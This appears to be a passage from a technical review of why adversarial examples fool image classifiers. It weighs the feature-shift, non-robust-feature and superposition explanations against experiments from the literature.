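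Alignment may work by making the loss smoother. Song and colleagues measured smoothness as the average Euclidean length of the loss gradient on natural test images. On Fashion-MNIST it was 5.84 for ordinary training, 5.52 for single-step training, 3.24 for ensemble training, 0.56 for provably robust training and 0.49 for ATDA. The five methods rank in the same order by their shifts under PGD, so the experiment does not show whether the smaller shift or the smoother loss made ATDA more accurate.

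A smoother loss could plausibly explain a large improvement. A perturbation of 0.1 in each of the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image has a Euclidean length of 2.8. If the loss were linear over that distance, an attack could raise it by up to 16 in the ordinary network but only 1.4 in the ATDA network. For comparison, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. But a small gradient at natural images does not guarantee robustness, because the loss may rise sharply a short distance away. An attack that follows gradients may then miss harmful perturbations, which is one more reason to prefer AutoAttack results to PGD results.

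Testing the effect of alignment would require a control that keeps everything else the same. For example, a researcher could train DIAL once with the usual discriminator and once with a discriminator given random domain labels. Both networks would have the same extra layers, training attack and label loss, but only the first could learn to match the domains. If the control also gained 0.7 points over TRADES under AutoAttack, domain matching would not be the reason for DIAL's gain.

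## Cases where feature shift and error come apart

The training experiments don't settle whether the shift causes the errors (premise 3). Another way to test this premise is to look for exceptions. If an attack can fool a network while the features still look natural, errors don't require unusual features. If one network makes more mistakes than another even though its features shift less, the size of the shift doesn't determine the error.

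### Giving one image the features of another

Most attacks aim for a wrong label and place no condition on the features. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the features directly. They took a source image, such as a photograph of a car, and a guide image, such as a photograph of a dog. They then searched for an image *x*′ that stays close to the source *s* in pixels but has nearly the same features as the guide *g*:

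minimize ‖*F*ₖ(*x*′) − *F*ₖ(*g*)‖² subject to ‖*x*′ − *s*‖∞ < ε,

where *F*ₖ gives the features at layer *k*. No label appears in this objective. The usual budget was 10/255, at which the changes were barely perceptible.

The main network was CaffeNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The attacks mostly matched features in its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 of them. Across 100 random source-guide pairs, CaffeNet never gave the attacked image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label 95% of the time. Five other networks gave the guide's label 97% to 100% of the time.

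The features moved most of the way to the guide. At a budget of 10/255, the remaining distance between the attacked image and the guide averaged 12% of the original distance between source and guide. It was 32% at 5/255 and 5% at 25/255. Only 8% of the attacked images stayed closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. This strongly supports premise 1 because it compares the displacement with the natural variation within a class. The attack was less successful in early layers, with 66% of the distance remaining in the second convolutional layer at 10/255.

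### Tests for outliers

Sabour and colleagues then checked whether the attacked features were outliers among natural ones. In their simplest test, the attacked image and its guide had the same three nearest natural neighbors in 71% of pairs on CaffeNet, and at least two in common in 95%. The figures for the other networks were equal or higher. The attacked features also lay in regions about as crowded as those around their guides. When they ranked images within a class by average distance to their three nearest neighbors, the attacked image and its guide typically differed by 6 percentile points on CaffeNet, and by less on the other networks.

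A second test fitted a Gaussian distribution around the guide, using 15 of its 20 nearest neighbors. The researchers compared the likelihoods this model gave to the attacked features, the other five neighbors, and ten natural images somewhat further away. The attacked features fitted the model well.

The third test doesn't assume a particular distribution. It compares the directions from a point *z* to *k* natural reference points *x*ᵢ with the directions from the guide to the same points:

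Ω(*z*, *g*) = (1/*k*) · Σ cos( angle between *x*ᵢ − *z* and *x*ᵢ − *g* ).

Suppose the guide is at (0, 0) and the reference points are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The guide scores 1, and a point at (0, 1) scores 0.71. A point at (0, 10), from which both reference points lie in nearly the same direction, scores 0.10. On this measure, too, the attacked features looked like natural features near the guide.

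All three tests examine one image at a time, so they could miss a small shift that many attacked images share. The Gaussian test is especially coarse because its fifteen points vary in at most 14 directions, and the model treats the thousands of remaining directions as uniform noise. A discriminator trained on large samples might still separate attacked images from natural ones, as in the earlier example of 640 slightly raised features. Sabour and colleagues left open whether a trained detector could recognize their images. Their results show that individual attacked images can have ordinary-looking features, but not that attacked and natural images have the same feature distribution.

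Attacks that aim only for a wrong label gave different results. When the researchers tested images made with Szegedy and colleagues' original method, the attacked features were not close to their nearest natural neighbor and did not fit a Gaussian around it. Features from a one-step version of the feature attack also fitted poorly. This agrees with the density and Mahalanobis scores from 2017 and 2018, which showed that common attacks often produce unusual features. An attacker can avoid producing them by aiming for natural features, at least on these tests.

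### What a feature match rules out

Adversarial features can lie within the natural distribution, as feature adversaries show. CaffeNet labeled the attacked car image "dog" because the image's features were close to those of a dog image that CaffeNet classified correctly. The classifier *C* received the kind of features it had been trained on, but the feature extractor *F* had produced the wrong ones for the car.

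The result is consistent with class-conditional shift, which occurs in every successful attack. But class-conditional shift can occur without any marginal shift, as the swapped-class example showed.

Feature matching could in principle be worse than a swap. Suppose an attacker could match features exactly and chose each guide at random from 1,000 equally common classes. The adversarial features would have the same distribution as the natural ones, so the divergence would be 0, but they would contain no information about the true label. After a swap, a new classifier could learn to reverse the labels. Here, every choice of *C* would be wrong on 99.9% of attacked images, so the constant λ in the error bound would be at least 0.999.

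Training may not be the main source of the weakness in *F*. Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on CaffeNet with random weights. At 10/255, 12% of the distance remained at the last hidden layer with orthonormal random weights, the same as in the trained network, and 26% remained with ordinary random weights. A random network was never trained on natural images, so its features can't have moved outside a region that training made reliable. This suggests that the architecture lets small pixel changes move features a long way. Attacks computed on a linear approximation of the trained network did not reproduce the effect and left at least 80% of the distance.

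The method often failed on low-resolution images and handwritten digits unless the perturbations were large enough to reveal traces of the guide image. It also worked poorly on a copy of CaffeNet retrained to recognize photographic styles. Most measurements of feature shift use small images such as those in CIFAR-10, where natural-looking adversarial features may be harder to produce.

### Feature attacks on newer models

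Later researchers extended feature matching to models that place several kinds of data in one feature space. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered an image or a sound so that its features came close to those of any chosen input of another type, such as text. The altered inputs misled image generation, text generation, classification and audio retrieval, although the attack used no knowledge of these tasks. A version of the attack that needed no access to the model's internals worked on Amazon's commercial Titan model. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) reports that such inputs also work on models with different encoders.

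An attack can also push an image's features away from their original values. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tests such an attack on general-purpose image models such as DINOv2, whose features serve many tasks. With a budget of 8/255, the attack subtracts the average feature vector and then minimizes the cosine similarity between the original and altered images' features. The same altered image could mislead both a classifier and a system that outlines objects, while attacks designed for one of these tasks transferred poorly to the other. Neither this attack nor the feature-matching attacks use *C*, so *C*'s decision rule cannot be the only weak point.

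People still see a car in the altered photograph, so if *F* is at fault, making it more robust should bring the similarities between its features closer to human judgments. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP and DINO models to resist max-norm attacks made their features agree better with human judgments about which of two images is more like a third.

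### Forty-eight small networks

Sabour and colleagues' images cause errors without having unusual features. A recent experiment appears to show the reverse, a network whose features shift the most but whose accuracy falls the least. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits each. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation budgets, with three networks per combination.

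The attacks differ in how they scale the gradient *q* of the loss:

- FGSM, as before, adds ε · sign(*q*);
- the Euclidean attack adds ε · *q* / ‖*q*‖₂, which gives the perturbation a Euclidean length of ε;
- the scaled-gradient attack adds ε · *q* / ‖*q*‖∞, which moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full budget.

If three pixels have gradients of 1, 0.1 and 0.05, FGSM moves each by ε, while the scaled-gradient attack moves them by ε, 0.1ε and 0.05ε.

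The researchers measured the 64 features of the last hidden layer on 1,000 test images. They report the MMD between natural and attacked features, the average paired displacement divided by the median distance between two natural images, and neighbor recovery. Neighbor recovery is the share of attacked images whose ten nearest natural neighbors include their own natural version.

At the largest budget, 32/255, networks trained on the scaled-gradient attack lost 17.3 points of accuracy under that attack, compared with 32.6 points for networks trained and tested on FGSM and 39.8 points for those trained and tested on the Euclidean attack. By this standard, scaled-gradient training gave the best defense, but its networks had the largest displacement, 0.233, and the lowest neighbor recovery, 30%. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that the same defenses can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and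 on feature stability.

### The effect of unequal attacks

The three attacks differed in strength. At the largest budget, the average Euclidean length of the perturbations was 2.63 for FGSM, 1.50 for the Euclidean attack and 0.64 for the scaled-gradient attack. Networks with ordinary training lost 85.6, 80.1 and 38.0 points, respectively. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that scaled-gradient training looked best partly because its own attack was the weakest.

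The two rankings also came from different attacks. Accuracy was measured under each network's own attack, while the displacement of 0.233 was averaged over all three attacks. The table compares the two measures under the same attack, at a budget of 32/255.

| Training | Accuracy lost, own attack | Displacement, own attack | Accuracy lost, FGSM | Displacement, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
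| Scaled-gradient | 17.3 points | 0.133 | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Under FGSM, the networks that lost more accuracy had larger displacements. The mismatch between accuracy loss and displacement also disappears when each defense is tested against its own attack, since the scaled-gradient networks then lose less accuracy and have smaller displacements. The headline result is therefore not good evidence against premise 3.

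The loss of accuracy doesn't shrink in proportion to feature displacement. Under FGSM attacks, scaled-gradient training reduced displacement 55% as much as FGSM training did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only 25% as much. This could happen even if displacement caused every error, because a prediction changes only when the features cross a decision boundary.

The measured shift also depends on the choice of feature space. Ismalej and colleagues took their main measurements after compressing the 64 features to three dimensions with M-PHATE, which builds a graph of nearby points and links each natural image to its attacked copy. Each link's weight depends on the pair's distance relative to that network's average, so a pair at the average distance gets the same weight in a stable network as in an unstable one. The three-dimensional distances may therefore misstate differences between networks.

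The reported results for the original 64 features show a clearer mismatch than the headline result. The table gives squared MMD under the Euclidean attack at the largest budget.

| Training | Accuracy lost | MMD², 64 features | MMD², three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1 points | 0.0152 | 0.0206 |
| Scaled-gradient | 66.6 points | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |
| FGSM | 47.0 points | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
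| Euclidean | 39.8 points | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |

In the original features, the scaled-gradient networks had the smallest marginal shift but lost more accuracy than either of the other defended groups. Every network faced the same attack, so differences in attack strength don't explain the result. The same order appeared at half the attack budget, although the differences there were within the variation between training runs. The mismatch between shift and accuracy loss disappeared in three dimensions. The mismatch in the original features may occur because MMD ignores labels and can miss features that move from one class's region to another's.

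Neighbor recovery shows that errors can occur even when an image's features move little. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks from 89.3% to 29.6%, but in the original 64 features, 87% of attacked images still had their natural version among their ten nearest neighbors. Most of these images had moved only a short distance across a decision boundary. After compression to three dimensions, only 25% of attacked images still had their natural version among their ten nearest neighbors.

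The p-values in this experiment also warrant caution. A permutation test assumes independent samples, but here the second sample consisted of altered copies of the first. Random splits put both versions of some images in the same group, which makes the groups less alike than the original samples, so the test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely. For the scaled-gradient networks under their own attack at 16/255, it gave a p-value of 0.997 in the original features, even though accuracy had fallen by about 9 points.

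These were small networks without convolutional layers, and they faced only single-step attacks. PGD might have ranked the defenses differently.

### One attack and the worst case

Even a perfect match between shift and error under one attack would leave a gap in the argument. A measured shift belongs to the distribution that one attack produced, while robust error depends on every perturbation within the budget. Because some attack achieves the worst result on each image, the total variation bound becomes

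robust error ≤ natural error + max over *A* of TV(natural pairs, pairs under *A*),

where *A* ranges over all attacks within the budget. Matching the features for one attack reduces one of these distances and guarantees nothing about the largest.

Suppose every input in the first class is the number −3, every input in the second is +3, and an attacker may change an input by up to 2. The network has one feature, and it predicts the first class when the feature is negative. For the first class, it computes these values:

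| Input | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The second class is the first with every sign reversed. An attack that always uses the full budget of 2 moves an input of −3 to −5 or −1, and the feature stays at −1. The paired displacement, the marginal shift and the class-conditional shift are all zero, and the attack causes no errors. A second attack moves every input by only 1, so −3 becomes −2 or −4 and the feature becomes +1. Every prediction is then wrong, so robust error is 100%, but a method that aligns features under the first attack has no shift to correct.

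### Training on too narrow an attack

Something similar happens in image classifiers. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 85.2% on natural images and 0.0% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. When they started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget, accuracy under PGD rose to 44.0% and natural accuracy barely changed. Doubling the step size, which pushed the perturbations back to the edge of the budget, returned accuracy under PGD to 0.0%.

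Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Like Song and colleagues, they blame the smaller perturbations that standard FGSM never produces, which are also the kind that fooled the network in the numerical example. They conclude that training examples need to cover the whole range of allowed perturbations. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) observed the failure around the 13th pass through the training data, when accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose as accuracy under PGD collapsed. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) found that the network's outputs on FGSM and PGD examples also diverged rapidly. After the collapse, researchers would learn little about PGD from measurements under FGSM alone.

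None of these networks was trained to match features, so the results show how the attacks differ, not that matching fails. They also provide some evidence for premise 3. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, tracked the average distance between natural and adversarial features at five points in a ResNet-18. At the first three points, the distance stayed small during stable training and jumped when accuracy under PGD collapsed. At the first point, a few channels accounted for most of the change.

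Zhao and colleagues then set the most affected feature channels to zero, which greatly improved accuracy on the attacked images and only slightly lowered it on natural ones. In another experiment, they trained the network with a penalty on the distance between the features of attacked images and those of the same images with random noise. A strong enough penalty prevented the collapse at the second measurement point, but at the other four the network either still collapsed or failed to learn.

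Changing the features and observing the effect gives better causal evidence than a correlation. But the attacked images in the first experiment were made for the unaltered network, and an attacker who knew which channels were missing might find other images that work. In the second experiment, preventing the collapse made little difference under AutoAttack, the strongest test. At 16/255, accuracy was 19.7% to 21.0% in the stable networks and 15.6% to 19.9% in those that collapsed. The results also concern a particular training failure, so ordinary networks may not have channels like the few responsible here.

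### Discriminators and unseen attacks

Researchers who train for feature alignment recognize that unseen attacks are a problem. Wang and colleagues describe it as domain generalization, in which a network trained on known attacks (the source domains) must also work on unseen ones (the target domains). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, say that networks trained on known types of adversarial example usually don't generalize well to new ones. Their method tries to keep only the features that carry class information under every attack.

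Bashivan and colleagues argue that if the discriminator in their method, AFD, has learned a general sign of attack, removing that sign could protect the network against any perturbation the discriminator would recognize. Two of their results fit this idea. The estimated divergence rises with the error gap, even under unfamiliar attacks. And although AFD trained only on max-norm PGD, it kept 62.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack with a Euclidean budget of 1, compared with 40.3% for adversarial training and 40.2% for TRADES.

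AutoAttack is the most important exception because it erased nearly all of AFD's lead over adversarial training. Either the discriminator did not detect much of the shift under AutoAttack, or the feature extractor did not remove it.

To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could train a discriminator only on natural and PGD features, freeze it, and then test it on equal numbers of natural and AutoAttack features. The best possible discriminator with access to true labels would be at least 74.3% accurate, because AFD's error gap under AutoAttack is 48.6 points. If the frozen discriminator scored well below 74.3%, it would have missed part of the shift that accompanies the errors. A score close to or above 74.3% would support Bashivan and colleagues' argument, especially if the discriminator did not simply check whether *C*'s prediction was wrong.

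The test should also include attacks that try to fool the classifier and the discriminator at once. Such attacks sharply reduced the power of the variance discrepancy test, so success against attacks that ignore the discriminator would not be enough. Finally, training against a discriminator that passed these tests should raise accuracy under AutoAttack by more than the same training without the discriminator.

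## Other explanations and what they say about the shift

The features of adversarial inputs often differ from those of natural inputs, but the difference could be a side effect of whatever makes the network fail. Two other proposed causes of the failure are the patterns that networks learn from their training data and the way networks store those patterns.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse. A feature, in their sense, is any function *u* that turns an image into a single number, such as one entry of *F*(*x*). Take two classes with labels *y* = −1 and *y* = +1, and scale *u* to average zero. The feature is useful if

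E[ *y* · *u*(*x*) ] > 0,

and robust if it still points to the right class under the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *y* · *u*(*x* + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, so it does not discourage the network from using non-robust ones.

Suppose two equally common classes differ in shape and texture. The shape score has a mean of −1 or +1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The texture score has a mean of −0.1 or +0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. On natural images, a rule that uses only texture has an error of 2.3%, a rule that uses only shape has an error of 15.9%, and the best rule that uses both has an error of 1.3%. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.2 can raise this last rule's error to 91% by using nearly all of the budget to change texture, which reverses the sign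 of the mean texture score. The same budget raises the error of the shape-only rule only to 21.2%.

In this example the attack causes a marginal shift, but the classification rule fails because it relies on texture, not because of the shift. Pooled over both classes, the shape scores and the texture scores each look almost exactly as they did before, but their combination changes. Natural inputs usually have shape and texture scores of the same sign and attacked inputs usually don't, so a discriminator that compares the signs is right 83% of the time. For a network that kept only texture, the attack would be the earlier swap of two classes, with no marginal shift and almost every prediction wrong.

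### The relabeling experiment

If attacks work by reversing useful patterns, the perturbations themselves should contain patterns found in natural images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. Perturb a training image, such as a dog, until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
2. Relabel the image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
3. Train a new network on such images alone, then test it on unmodified images with correct labels.

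One version used a random new label for each image. The other used a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes. The table gives accuracy on unmodified test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
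| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images is paired with the wrong class. A network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would misclassify real dogs. A network that recognizes real cats after this training must have learned something in the perturbations that real cats also have.

The result counts against a strong version of the feature-shift explanation. If an attack only pushed features into a region where *C* was untrained and its outputs were arbitrary, there would be no reason for another network to learn about natural cats from the perturbations. But the attacked features may still be unnatural, because an image can combine real cat and dog patterns in a way that no photograph does.

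The version with random labels is weaker evidence. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabeled images. When the labels followed the fixed rule, it reached 6.8%, below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

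Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network produced the same features for both. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with some robustness. When they matched the features of an ordinary network instead, the altered images still looked mostly like the unrelated ones, much as feature adversaries do. Training on these images gave good natural accuracy but almost no robustness.

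### Entangled features

Non-robust features could be quirks of a dataset or small parts of patterns that people recognize, as the texture of a dog's nose is part of a dog. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested this by training a network on images relabeled by a fixed rule, so that only non-robust features could help it. They then tested the network on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been at or below chance.

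Accuracy was 22% to 24% on nine ImageNet classes, about twice the chance rate, and 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. This is reasonable evidence that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, although the CIFAR-10 effect is small. Entanglement would also help explain why attacked features look unusual. If a dog's outline and the fine texture of its nose nearly always occur together, an attack that changes only the texture produces a rare combination.

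### Attacks without useful patterns

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fools one CIFAR-10 network while ten others still classify the image correctly. At a budget of 8/255, it succeeded 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD. But a newly trained network predicted the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with these images, the trained network's accuracy on normal test images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD images.

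A perturbation can therefore fool a network without containing anything useful to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The feature-shift explanation may explain Nakkiran's attack better than it explains PGD. A researcher could check this by running both attacks on one network at the same budget and comparing the marginal shifts they produce.

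Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The network also fitted the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 could then flip almost every prediction. The data contained no fragile pattern to learn, and overfitting alone made the network vulnerable.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses another objection, that the relabeled images merely let the new network copy the old one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the result holds across different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It may be learning the same features, but that is what they claim happens. They add that Nakkiran's images also match the old network's predictions, yet a new network trained on them learns nothing about the normal labels.

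In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on images with only robust or only non-robust features, using labels in one method and no labels in three others. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural CIFAR-10 images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Training on the robust images also gave little robustness, with 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack in one test at 4/255.

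These results narrow the account but don't refute it. A shortcut that works only for networks trained with labels can still explain why those networks fail, and nearly all the networks in this literature were trained that way.

### Superposition

A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it. A feature now means a direction in a layer's activation space. If feature *i* is present with strength *aᵢ* and has the direction *vᵢ*, of length 1, the layer holds the vector

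*h* = Σ *aᵢvᵢ*.

To read feature *j* back, a later layer can project *h* onto *vⱼ*, which gives

*vⱼ* · *h* = *aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*), summed over *i* ≠ *j*.

The sum is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the feature directions are at right angles to each other, but a space can have only as many such directions as it has dimensions.

Three features can be stored in two dimensions with directions 120 degrees apart, so that *vᵢ* · *vⱼ* is −½ for each pair. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 0.4, the three readings are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the input exactly. This works as long as features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

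An attacker who can change each strength by up to 0.2 can turn (0.4, 0, 0) into (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The three directions then cancel, so *h* becomes zero. The reading for feature 1 falls from 0.4 to 0, although the feature still has half its original strength. With three dimensions and no interference, the same attack would have left a reading of 0.2. In general, the attacker can move reading *j* by ε · Σ |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, the same kind of sum that lets many small pixel changes add up in a linear unit.

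The attacked input in this example is unusual because all three features are present at once. The layer's activations are not unusual, since they form a zero vector, as they do for an input with no features. Superposition can therefore cause errors with or without a marginal shift at a given layer.

### Changing superposition and robustness

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this by intervening on both superposition and robustness. They trained networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Making the features sparser tends to increase how many a network stores, and vulnerability rose along with the number stored per dimension. Adversarial training reduced that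 number.

Vulnerability evidently depends on how the features are arranged as well as on their number. It dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. With the same number of entries, the reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, and Gorton and Lewis did not directly change superposition in these networks.

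The same experiment measured a feature shift in the last stage of ResNet-18, where natural images activated 126 dictionary entries on average and PGD images activated 351. Gorton and Lewis expected an increase, since attacks that exploit interference should activate many features at once. The feature-shift explanation also predicts an increase, because a dictionary fitted to natural activations may need more entries to describe unusual ones. FGSM raised the count only to 128.

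Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They counted the dictionary entries that a layer effectively uses, giving less weight to rarely used ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the count by up to 50% in early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in deep ones. Across their experiments, adversarial training tended to add features in wide networks on easy tasks and remove them in narrow networks on hard tasks. ImageNet is a hard task for a ResNet-18, so both sets of results may be right. But if networks can become more robust while storing more features, reducing superposition can't be the only way adversarial training works.

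### Predicting the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, derive the attack from the arrangement of the features. Their simplest network is linear. It compresses evidence for *k* classes into fewer than *k* dimensions with a matrix *W*, then scores each class *c* with a vector *w*_c. Under a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation for turning class *a* into class *b* is proportional to

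*W*ᵀ(*w*_b − *w*_a).

The perturbations that PGD found matched this direction closely, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. The match is less striking because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. A better test gave the network as many dimensions as classes. Across 1,000 attempts at every budget tested, no attack changed the prediction without also changing the true answer.

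The transfer results are the most distinctive evidence for superposition. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied the correlations between inputs for different classes. With independent inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. With a stronger pattern of correlations, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

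Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores, and used the class vectors to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. Interference can still occur in a wide layer if the network uses only a few of its dimensions. In CIFAR-10 transformers with 384 features and no narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the features' variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between class vectors could therefore matter even in WideResNet-28-10, which has 640 features for ten classes, if training confines those features to a few directions. Stevinson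 and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Three questions for each explanation

| | Feature shift | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do small changes suffice? | Layers amplify them until the features leave the region where *C* was trained | Some patterns that predict the label are themselves small | Small changes to many features add up through interference |
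| Why do attacks transfer? | No direct answer | Networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data | Similar data lead networks to arrange features alike |
| Why does adversarial training help? | It teaches *C* the attacked features or makes *F* stop moving them | The network stops relying on fragile patterns | The network stores fewer features or arranges them more safely |
| What is the shift? | The cause of the errors | A symptom of reversing some patterns and not others | A possible effect of interference |

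The transfer of attacks between networks separates the accounts most clearly. Shared patterns can explain why two networks choose the same wrong label, as they did for 52.1% of the PGD attacks in Nakkiran's test. Attacked features could be unusual in both networks, but that alone doesn't explain the matching labels. Springer and colleagues report that attacks computed on slightly robust networks transfer better than attacks computed on ordinary ones, especially when they target a particular label. They suggest this is because networks share more of their robust features than of their other features.

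On the other two questions, the accounts are mostly compatible because they describe different stages of the same attack. An attacker might reverse a fragile pattern, interference might carry the change into other features, and the resulting activations might form a combination that natural images rarely produce. Non-robust features would also explain the conflict in the two-task hypothesis, since fragile patterns raise accuracy on natural images but lower it under attack.

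*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects non-robust features to superposition in a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. With ordinary training, the network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. However, the weak features were unlikely to survive adversarial training, because the attack budget was several times their largest possible value.

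The accounts conflict over the stronger claim that *C* fails because attacked features are unlike those it was trained on. In the other two accounts, *C* can fail even on features that resemble its training data, as it does with feature adversaries. Class-conditional shift doesn't help to choose between the accounts, because every successful attack produces it and reporting it only restates the error. Marginal shift is more informative, but reversed patterns and interference can also produce it.

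None of the three explanations, including feature shift, can fully explain why feature adversaries also work on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no fragile patterns, and its features have not been fitted to any data.
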